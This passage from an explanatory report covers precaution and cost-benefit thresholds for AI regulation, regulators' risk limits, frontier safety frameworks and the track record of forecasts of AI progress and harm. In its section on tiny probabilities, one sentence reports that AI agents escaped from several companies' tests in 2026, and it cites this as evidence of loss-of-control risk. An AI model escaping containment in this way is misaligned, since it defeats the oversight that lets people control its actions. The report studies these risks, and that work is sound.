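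0.2 × [0.7 × (10 + 100*d*) + 0.3 × 100] = 7.4 + 14*d*,

and waiting is better only if *d* is below about 0.19. If nobody runs the test at all, waiting is the same as never acting and costs $20 billion. Research on leaded gasoline lapsed in this way after 1926.

Until 2023, White House guidance told American agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but also warned that delay has costs. Sunstein points out that an agency will usually struggle to calculate those costs because it lacks the information it is waiting for.

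### Option value

In economics, option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry, in the same year, developed the idea for irreversible decisions such as building on wild land. Suppose a development would earn $10 million, and the land it destroys is equally likely to be worth nothing or $18 million. Building now gains $1 million on average. Waiting to learn the land's value, and building only if it is worth nothing, gains $5 million on average. Even a developer who doesn't mind risk should therefore wait, although building now is profitable on average.

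Option value is easy to overstate. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of what people learn during a delay from the net value of delaying. Suppose that in the one-year test example, a tenth of the harm becomes unavoidable during the year. A government that is going to wait anyway gains $8 billion from the test, because it avoids paying for a measure it doesn't need. But the delay costs $2 billion in extra harm, so waiting is only $6 billion better than acting at once.

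Companies often cite option value as an argument against regulation, while environmentalists cite it in favor. Either side can be right, because a policy's cost may be irreversible, as may the harm it is meant to prevent, as the OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies. Similarly, a start-up that closes because of a new rule may not reopen if the government repeals the rule.

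The one-year example can include both problems. Suppose the government acts now and repeals the measure if the test clears the product, but cannot recover a share *s* of the cost. Acting now costs 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10*s*, or 2 + 8*s*, on average. Waiting for the reliable test costs 2 + 20*d*, so acting now is better if *s* is less than 2.5 times *d*. If a tenth of the harm would become unavoidable in a year (*d* = 0.1), the government should act now as long as repeal would recover more than three-quarters of the cost. This supports the SEC's decision to introduce circuit breakers as a six-month trial, which it could have ended at little cost.

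The best time to act also depends on how fast people learn about the harm. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a climate model in which waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly. If they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point, early action is better. AI is a hard case because developers often replace their models.

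### One in a thousand and one in a billion

The best-known American numbers for acceptable risk come from the Benzene decision of 1980. Benzene, a chemical found in gasoline and solvents, causes leukaemia at high concentrations. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had cut the permitted amount in the air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had no direct evidence of leukaemia at 10. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the lowest feasible limit.

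The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit because OSHA had not found that workers faced a significant risk under the old one. Justice John Paul Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapour. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion.

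Stevens also wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that a significant risk existed. This standard applies to the agency's confidence that the risk is significant, not to each worker's chance of getting leukaemia. An agency could meet it by being 51 per cent sure that a chemical kills one worker in a thousand. Stevens wrote that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket", and he allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

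In his examples, the risk that counts is a million times larger than the one that doesn't, but the smaller risk is for a single drink and the larger is for regular exposure. Someone who has five drinks of that water a day for 70 years takes the smaller risk about 128,000 times, which adds up to roughly one in 7,800. A numerical limit means little unless it specifies a period of time or an amount of exposure.

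OSHA might have won if it had calculated the risk. An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is at most one worker in 2,000, half the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. OSHA dismissed the estimate as unreliable and offered no figure of its own. In 1987 it adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk.

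### How other regulators set limits

Britain had a public debate about acceptable risk after an inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on "tolerable" risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. According to the HSE, this use of the word was new. Its later guide, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, extended the approach beyond nuclear power.

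The British system divides risks into three bands. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Below a lower limit, it is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

In the middle band, officials make the same comparison as for the action threshold but favour safety. For instance, if they treat a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it is more than three times the benefit, they divide the threshold by three. The restriction on AI models in the earlier example would then be justified at a probability of 2.7 per cent instead of 8 per cent.

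Most of the limits below come from a survey in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). The figure for British workers is from King's College London's *Concepts of Risk*, and the American nuclear goals are from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

| Risk | Limit |
|---|---|
| Death of a British worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public from a British nuclear plant | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
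| Prompt death, from a reactor accident, of someone living near an American nuclear plant | 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents |
| Fatal cancer from an American nuclear plant among people living near it | 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes |
| A failure that prevents an American aircraft from flying and landing safely | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| An accident that kills 1,000 people, British transport of dangerous substances | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable below 1 in a million |
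| An accident that kills 1,000 people, Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Unacceptable above 1 in a billion a year, acceptable below 1 in 100 billion |

For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the Swiss upper limit is 100,000 times stricter than the British one. Tunnels and trucks differ in their benefits and in the cost of making them safer, but probably not by that much. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically worked out costs and benefits. The limits are useful because everyone knows them in advance, but they don't establish a correct level of safety.

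An action threshold of 8 per cent can be reasonable even where the limit on risk is 1 in 10,000, because the limit sets how dangerous an activity may be, while the threshold is the probability of harm above which one particular measure is worth paying for. Any regulator in the table would consider a 5 per cent chance of a $100 billion catastrophe far too high, but the restriction would still be a poor way to spend $2 billion, and the government should look for a cheaper or more effective measure.

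### Risk thresholds for AI

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that require the developer to add safeguards once a model has them. Koessler and colleagues would base these on risk thresholds, which set the acceptable likelihood and severity of a harm. A regulator or company would first choose the acceptable risk, then map the steps by which a model could cause the harm, and finally work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit.

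For example, suppose society will accept a new model that raises the yearly chance of a major biological attack by up to 1 in 10,000, and that 20 groups attempt one each year. To stay within that limit, the model must raise each group's chance of success by no more than 5 in a million. No trial with volunteers could detect a change that small. A company can test whether the model answers difficult laboratory questions correctly, but it has to judge how those answers affect an attacker's chances.

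Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. They think setting the acceptable risk beforehand would stop a company from deciding that whatever risk its finished model poses is fine. But a company could still meet the threshold by producing a low estimate. One remedy they suggest is to ask different outside experts about each step of an attack, so that no single person controls the result.

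The answer also depends on the baseline used to measure marginal risk, because a company that compares its model only with its competitors' models can use their recklessness to excuse its own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use different baselines and that capability thresholds are still the usual substitute for likelihood and severity.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Most have since described severity more clearly than probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the companies' published policies partly on whether they set a limit that combines numbers for severity and probability. One framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but scores 0 per cent on this point because it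 attaches no probability to any specific risk. xAI uses a much lower severity, 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Readers cannot tell from either severity figure whether the company would release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing that harm.

Some campaigners prefer red lines, which forbid certain uses or capabilities outright. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces this idea to arms control and to the ethics of absolute constraints. Once people have agreed on a red line, they don't need to argue about probability, but they still need to decide what evidence shows that a model has crossed it.

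*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that policymakers should sometimes change safety standards before testing is complete, based on interim results from people trying to make a model misbehave. It adds that cost-benefit analysis can support precaution when AI is closely connected to other systems, because one failure can set off others. In the formula, these connections increase *L* and so lower the threshold. They might also make the measure less effective, if damage spreads faster than anyone can respond, which would raise the threshold.

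### Precaution with risks on both sides

The formula requires officials to count the harm a measure does as well as the harm it prevents. Sunstein objects to the strong precautionary principle mainly because its supporters often forget to count both. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls the principle "paralyzing" because regulation creates risks too. A government that must avoid every step that might cause serious harm can neither approve a new medicine, which could have side effects, nor refuse it, which could leave people to die of the disease.

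Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, tend to think of nature as harmless, and fear dangers that come easily to mind. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. But he agrees that a low probability of disaster can justify precautions, and gives counterterrorism spending as an example. His criticism therefore gives little reason to reject the weak version of the principle in the Rio Declaration, or the action threshold.

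The cost of an AI rule includes the benefits it delays. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks, because regulation would obstruct progress that brings extraordinary benefits. If the restriction in the earlier example also delayed $30 billion of benefits, its cost would be $32 billion, and no probability of a $100 billion catastrophe could justify it. The argument is much weaker against the reporting rule, which delays almost nothing. It also depends on the catastrophe not being large enough to wipe out the benefits too.

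### Gardiner's defence

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended precaution for a narrower set of cases, with an example that Sunstein quotes. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, B is the sensible choice. Choosing B follows the "maximin" rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

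Gardiner took three conditions for using this rule from John Rawls's work on justice. The person choosing must have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and find the worst outcome hard to accept. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. He thought climate change met these conditions because its effects could be catastrophic, while the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions.

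Economists have objected that maximin makes sense only for someone who is infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that people can assign probabilities, and Gardiner's rule is for cases where they can't. He is more worried by the rule's condition that people care little about the gains they would give up. If avoiding a catastrophe requires no sacrifice, the choice is obvious without the rule, and if it requires a large one, the condition isn't met. Sunstein thinks it isn't met for AI, because eliminating every worst case would mean giving up enormous gains in health, safety and income.

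That is true of a ban on advanced AI, but Gardiner's conditions can still apply to a particular measure. A reporting rule that costs $50 million is a very small sacrifice for reducing the risk of a $100 billion disaster. Someone who thinks all probabilities of AI catastrophe are meaningless could accept the rule on Gardiner's grounds, as long as the danger is realistic and the rule would help.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, though he finds it attractive in some circumstances. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it to avoid the $10 million loss, even though that loss is trivial. Sunstein would instead compare how bad the worst case is with how much people lose by avoiding it, which regulators can do even without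 knowing the probabilities.

Officials who have a range of probabilities can give extra weight to bad outcomes without using maximin. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two ways to justify this. One is to assume the worst about probabilities that nobody can estimate precisely. If experts put the chance of catastrophe between 1 and 10 per cent, and the restriction is worthwhile above 8 per cent, an official who uses the top of the range would adopt it, while one who uses the middle would not. The other is to give severe losses more weight than their dollar value, even when the probabilities are known. If a $100 billion disaster counts as much as $200 billion of ordinary losses, the restriction's threshold falls to 4 per cent.

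### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The formula gives strange results when the loss is human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the loss is $80,000 trillion, before counting future generations. A probability of one in ten million would then justify the $2 billion restriction. An equally effective measure costing $1 trillion would need a probability of only one in 20,000. The economist Martin Weitzman raised a similar problem for climate policy in 2009, arguing that a small chance of extreme warming could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis.

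People can imagine an almost unlimited number of disasters with a one in ten million chance of happening, and no evidence could distinguish that probability from one in ten billion. Acting on such small chances resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Critics reply that a god might punish people for believing without evidence. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* describes the philosopher Neil Manson's use of the same objection against extreme precaution, since the precautions might themselves cause a catastrophe.

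Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million and a restriction would prevent a quarter of that risk, or 2.5 in ten million. If the restriction also had a 3 in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps by helping a less careful developer take the lead, it would do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate either number well enough to know which is larger. If the original risk were 10 per cent, the restriction would reduce it by 2.5 percentage points, and far-fetched ways for it to backfire would no longer matter, though realistic ones still would.

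Many defenders of precaution therefore require a minimum level of plausibility. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement", while other philosophers borrow the legal principle of ignoring trifles. If the threshold were one in a million, someone could divide a risk of 5 in a million into ten scenarios, each below the threshold, and ignore them all. American rocket regulators avoided this problem when they replaced separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit for all three combined.

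Evidence for the mechanism is probably a better basis for the minimum than a number. Loss of control over AI agents meets this standard, because agents escaped from several companies' tests in 2026. Officials would still have to estimate how likely such an escape is to become a catastrophe before they could use the formula to justify an expensive restriction.

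## Are forecasts of AI harm reliable enough to base rules on?

Officials need a probability to compare an AI risk with an action threshold. If the harm has never happened, the estimate usually comes from people's judgement. Forecasters do well on many ordinary questions, but they have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve, and nobody can yet check their forecasts of catastrophe.

### Making and scoring a forecast

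A forecasting question needs a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. One example is whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people before the end of 2050. A forecast that AI "will be dangerous" is too vague to score. Each forecaster gives a probability, often with written reasons, and the organisers usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked.

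The standard measure of forecast accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. The score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over all the questions, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 per cent to an event that happens and 30 per cent to one that doesn't. The squared differences are 0.04 and 0.09, so the score is 0.065. Someone who gives 50 per cent on every question scores 0.25.

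The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecast doesn't affect the first part, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The score also measures more than calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it rains one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella.

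### Why rare events defeat the score

Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 1 per cent chance, and another gives each 3 per cent. The chance that none of the events happens is 37 per cent if the first forecaster is right and 5 per cent if the second is. Seeing none of them happen would therefore favour the lower forecast, but even that limited evidence requires 100 comparable events.

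When the true probability of an event is 1 per cent, the Brier score barely separates a forecaster who says 1 per cent from one who says 3 per cent. The second forecaster's expected score is worse by only 0.0004, whereas a single event that happens adds almost 0.01 to either forecaster's average over 100 questions, so luck affects their scores far more than skill does. Yet a threefold error in the probability can easily change whether a measure seems worth its cost.

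Forecasts of human extinction are hard to test because there is only one event to observe. If one group puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent and another puts it at 0.38 per cent, both expect humanity to survive, so survival would be little evidence of which forecast was better. Someone who trusted the two groups equally today and was still alive in 2100 should favour the lower forecast by only 50.7 per cent to 49.3 per cent.

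### The tournament of 2022

Those two figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together specialists in the relevant dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another.

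According to the Longterm Wiki, the median specialist put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, and months of structured debate barely narrowed the gap. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, specialists put the risk at 12 per cent and superforecasters at about 2 per cent.

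Three years later the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it reports the probabilities that each group had given to four results in AI that did happen:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
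| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Because language models improved faster than expected and that affected every test, the four surprises count for less than four independent mistakes would. The forecasters were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not expect all technology to move slowly.

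Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't clearly beat the rule that continued the trend.

People who did well on the short-term questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-term risk than people who did badly, so the check doesn't show who was right about extinction. Specialists were less wrong about AI's abilities, which is a modest reason to listen to them, but someone who correctly predicts AI's abilities can still misjudge whether it will kill people.

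### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists and people from industry (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In August and September 2025 the panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, of which people had solved one in 25 years. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and a 60 per cent chance by 2040.

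In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters had that summer given only a 5 per cent chance of such a result within the year.

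Some of the forecasts were low because of the prize's rules rather than the mathematics. Panellists pointed out that the rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible to meet. Two people who expected the same progress could therefore give very different forecasts, depending on how they read the question.

Specialists have also underestimated AI progress in software. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasts for years, predicted in January 2026 that by December the best model would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Within weeks a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative, though the estimate for the new model was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to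 66 hours. Similarly, experts on the institute's panel predicted in the spring that the best model would manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

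Forecasts of AI progress don't all err in the same direction. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, first put the real pace at about 65 per cent of the predicted one and later raised this to about 75 per cent. Forecasts from a 2016 survey of AI researchers were not consistently too early or too late. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, AI Impacts gave them a Brier score of 0.21 and found that moving all the predicted dates earlier or later would have made the score worse.

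A regulator could have a good forecast of a model's test scores and still badly overestimate what people can do with it at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of research tasks that models complete with 80 per cent success. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

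### What the panel expects to go wrong

The panel forecast AI harms in May and June 2026. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Experts thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly 31 per cent by then. Most expected it to come from a cyberattack or from errors in power, water or similar systems.

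For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median expert's answer depended on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

So how likely experts think a catastrophe is depends heavily on the pace of AI progress, which forecasters have predicted least accurately. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the "rapid" one it matches or surpasses the best people at almost everything.

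Such numbers can easily mislead. The institute first reported that experts in an earlier wave saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030. But as titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came. Someone who gave rapid progress no chance would still answer 25 per cent if they expected a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute corrected its wording and maintained that its main findings stood.

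### The objection of Narayanan and Kapoor

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a "reference class". AI catastrophe has no reference class, because nothing similar has happened and people disagree about which past events are comparable. There is also no well-tested theory of AI from which to calculate the risk. The remaining method is personal judgement, but a good record of forecasting elections or oil prices doesn't show that a forecaster can judge very rare events well.

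They concluded that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including a very low one.

Critics of the numerical forecasts are largely right. In the 2022 tournament, for example, accuracy on short-term questions gave no indication of whose long-term estimates to believe. But this doesn't justify ignoring the risk, because officials who do nothing are in effect assuming that the probability is below every threshold for action, and that judgement has no track record either. Defenders of forecasting have responded to the criticism by breaking the problem into nearer-term steps, using conditional forecasts, and reporting a range instead of one number.

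### Forecasting the nearer steps

A catastrophe requires a chain of events, and researchers can score forecasters on their predictions of the early ones. For a biological attack, an AI model has to supply enough knowledge of virology, a novice has to be able to use that knowledge in a laboratory, somebody has to try, and the attempt has to succeed. Researchers now have some evidence on the first two steps.

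*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most thought AI would not match a leading team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Forecasters then made the opposite mistake about the laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in making a virus. A randomly chosen half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the results:

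| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages work out to five people in one group and four in the other. The trial is good evidence against the large benefit that most forecasters expected, but it can't rule out a small one. It also provides little evidence about the stronger models of late 2026. The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard it is for beginners.

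This reply to Narayanan and Kapoor partly succeeds. Researchers can replace guesses with measurements for the steps they can test, and the trial slightly lowered the median forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. But nobody has good data on how many people will attempt an attack, and errors multiply from one step to the next. If the estimates for four steps were each twice as high as they should be, the final probability would be 16 times too high.

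### Conditional forecasts

The 2025 epidemic study relied on conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another happens. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the team of virologists on the test.

The experts also considered a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. They put the risk in that world at 1.25 per cent, or 0.4 per cent if AI companies prevented jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. On these figures, the two safeguards together would remove about two-thirds of the total risk and nearly nine-tenths of the risk AI had added. This is the most useful part of the study for a regulator because it estimates both how likely the harm is and how much safeguards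 would reduce it.

These estimates are rough, though. Oddly, they put the risk higher if AI reaches a certain test score than if half of all non-experts could make influenza. A later survey by Parry and colleagues provides a partial check. AI had already passed the virology test by then, so the earlier study would suggest a risk of about 1.5 per cent for 2028. Forecasters in the later survey said 0.3 per cent, even though its definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. Most of them had not taken part in the earlier study and may always have been less worried, but the comparison gives little reason to think that forecasters will revise their views as much as a conditional forecast implies.

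A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still mislead about cause and effect. Alexander uses the example of an election. If voters throw out a government because of a recession, the economy may do badly under the winners even though they didn't harm it. The same problem could be serious for forecasts about regulation. Suppose that in dangerous conditions the risk of a catastrophe is 4 per cent, or 2 per cent if the government restricts AI, and that in safe conditions it is 0.5 per cent. If the government acts only when conditions are dangerous, accurate forecasters will say 2 per cent if there is a restriction and 0.5 per cent if there isn't. A careless reader would think the restriction quadruples the risk, when it actually halves the risk in dangerous conditions. The epidemic study reduced this problem by specifying what AI could do before asking about safeguards.

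### Ranges

A median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the forecasts for an outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference.

Sunstein's breakeven analysis can still help when forecasts vary this widely. At $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths is a loss of $1 trillion. A reporting rule that costs $50 million a year and prevents a twentieth of the risk would be worth its cost if the chance of that loss were above 0.1 per cent. Forecasters would disagree about the rule because some of their estimates are above that figure and others are below it. A $50 billion restriction that prevents a quarter of the risk would need a chance above 20 per cent, so almost none of them could support it on these grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar way of choosing measures.

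The true result could lie well outside the range of most forecasts, so their spread isn't a margin of error. In 2022, nearly everyone underestimated AI's test scores.

### Harms that happen every year

The case for using forecasts is much stronger for fraud and cyberattacks, because they happen constantly and somebody counts them. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The institute's panel forecast these losses too:

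| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Losses doubled between 2022 and 2025. If they kept doubling every three years, they would pass $80 billion in 2031, more than the panel's median forecast even for rapid progress. The panel may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but extrapolating past trends did at least as well as individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, so an official should ask what those reasons are. The FBI's next annual figures will show which forecast is closer, and a regulator can adjust every year after that.

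The FBI counts only what victims report, and its total doesn't show how much of the crime involved AI. A forecast of losses could more easily justify stronger fraud protection at banks than a restriction on AI models.

Past data can also stop being useful for forecasting when the technology changes. A long record of small thefts is little help in predicting an attack that shuts down a national power grid. Forecasters have almost as little evidence about that kind of event as they do about a biological attack.

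### AI systems as forecasters

Governments may soon get most of their forecasts from AI. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its test. That was about four months before the date it had extrapolated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

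The comparison is weakened by the fact that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the different questions. Their score on market questions is also based on only 57 questions, according to *The copier line*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems may be copying the market. When the institute showed one earlier model the market prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. AI systems can copy a market only where one exists, and people have little reason to bet on human extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

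*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the newest direct contest between AI and human forecasters. It compared ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points per question. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

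AI makes forecasting much cheaper, so an agency could ask thousands of detailed questions about the early steps towards a harm and score the answers. Rare events would still be a problem, because AI systems have no more past catastrophes to learn from than people do. Alexander also reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that they too have underestimated AI progress. To study cause and effect, the institute is testing them on a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved position in the game, change one thing and see what follows, but they can't do that with a law.

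### When a forecast has legal force

Nearly all these forecasters had little to gain from any particular answer. That would change if a number above some level started a restriction.

A scoring rule rewards honesty, but the reward can be tiny compared with what is at stake. Suppose an expert thinks a harm has a 10 per cent chance but reports 2 per cent. The expected Brier score worsens by 0.08², or 0.0064. If the organisers pay $1,000 per point of Brier score, the lie costs $6.40 on average, which an employer who stands to lose $300 million from a delayed release would hardly notice. A campaigner who wants the restriction has the same reason to exaggerate the risk.

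Taking the median protects against a few dishonest answers. If 18 panel members say 2 per cent and three say 50, the average is almost 9 per cent but the median is still 2. The median doesn't help if someone picks the panel to get a particular result. Even when everyone is honest, people who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, while people who think it safe are more likely to build it. The Surgeon General avoided a similar problem in 1962 only by excluding most of the people who had studied smoking.

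A forecaster's motives don't prove the forecast wrong. *The Economist*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims about AI were made "with at least one eye on marketing", but Todd found that company leaders' predictions of AI progress were more accurate than most. Their record on harm could be quite different, because predicting harm might bring regulation instead of investors.

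Herding is harder to detect than lying. Forecasters have a reason to stay close to the group, because someone who is wrong alone may not be invited back. Organisers can strengthen that incentive if they score questions about the distant future by how well each person predicts the rest of the panel's answers. Forecasts of an outbreak moved much closer together after Parry and colleagues showed participants both the laboratory results and one another's answers. Because participants saw both at once, the survey can't show whether they learned from the evidence or followed the group. An agency can at least collect private forecasts before any discussion and publish them alongside the later ones.

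Basing rules on forecasts would make the forecasts harder to score. If a forecast of an epidemic leads a government to require DNA screening and no epidemic follows, the forecaster may have been wrong, or the screening may have worked.

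## How could a forecast trigger be written into a rule?

A trigger is a condition, chosen in advance, that starts a particular measure as soon as it is met. Stock exchanges' circuit breakers are triggers that activate only after a price has moved. Humanitarian agencies have written forecasts into their triggers so that aid goes out before a disaster happens.

### Paying people before a flood

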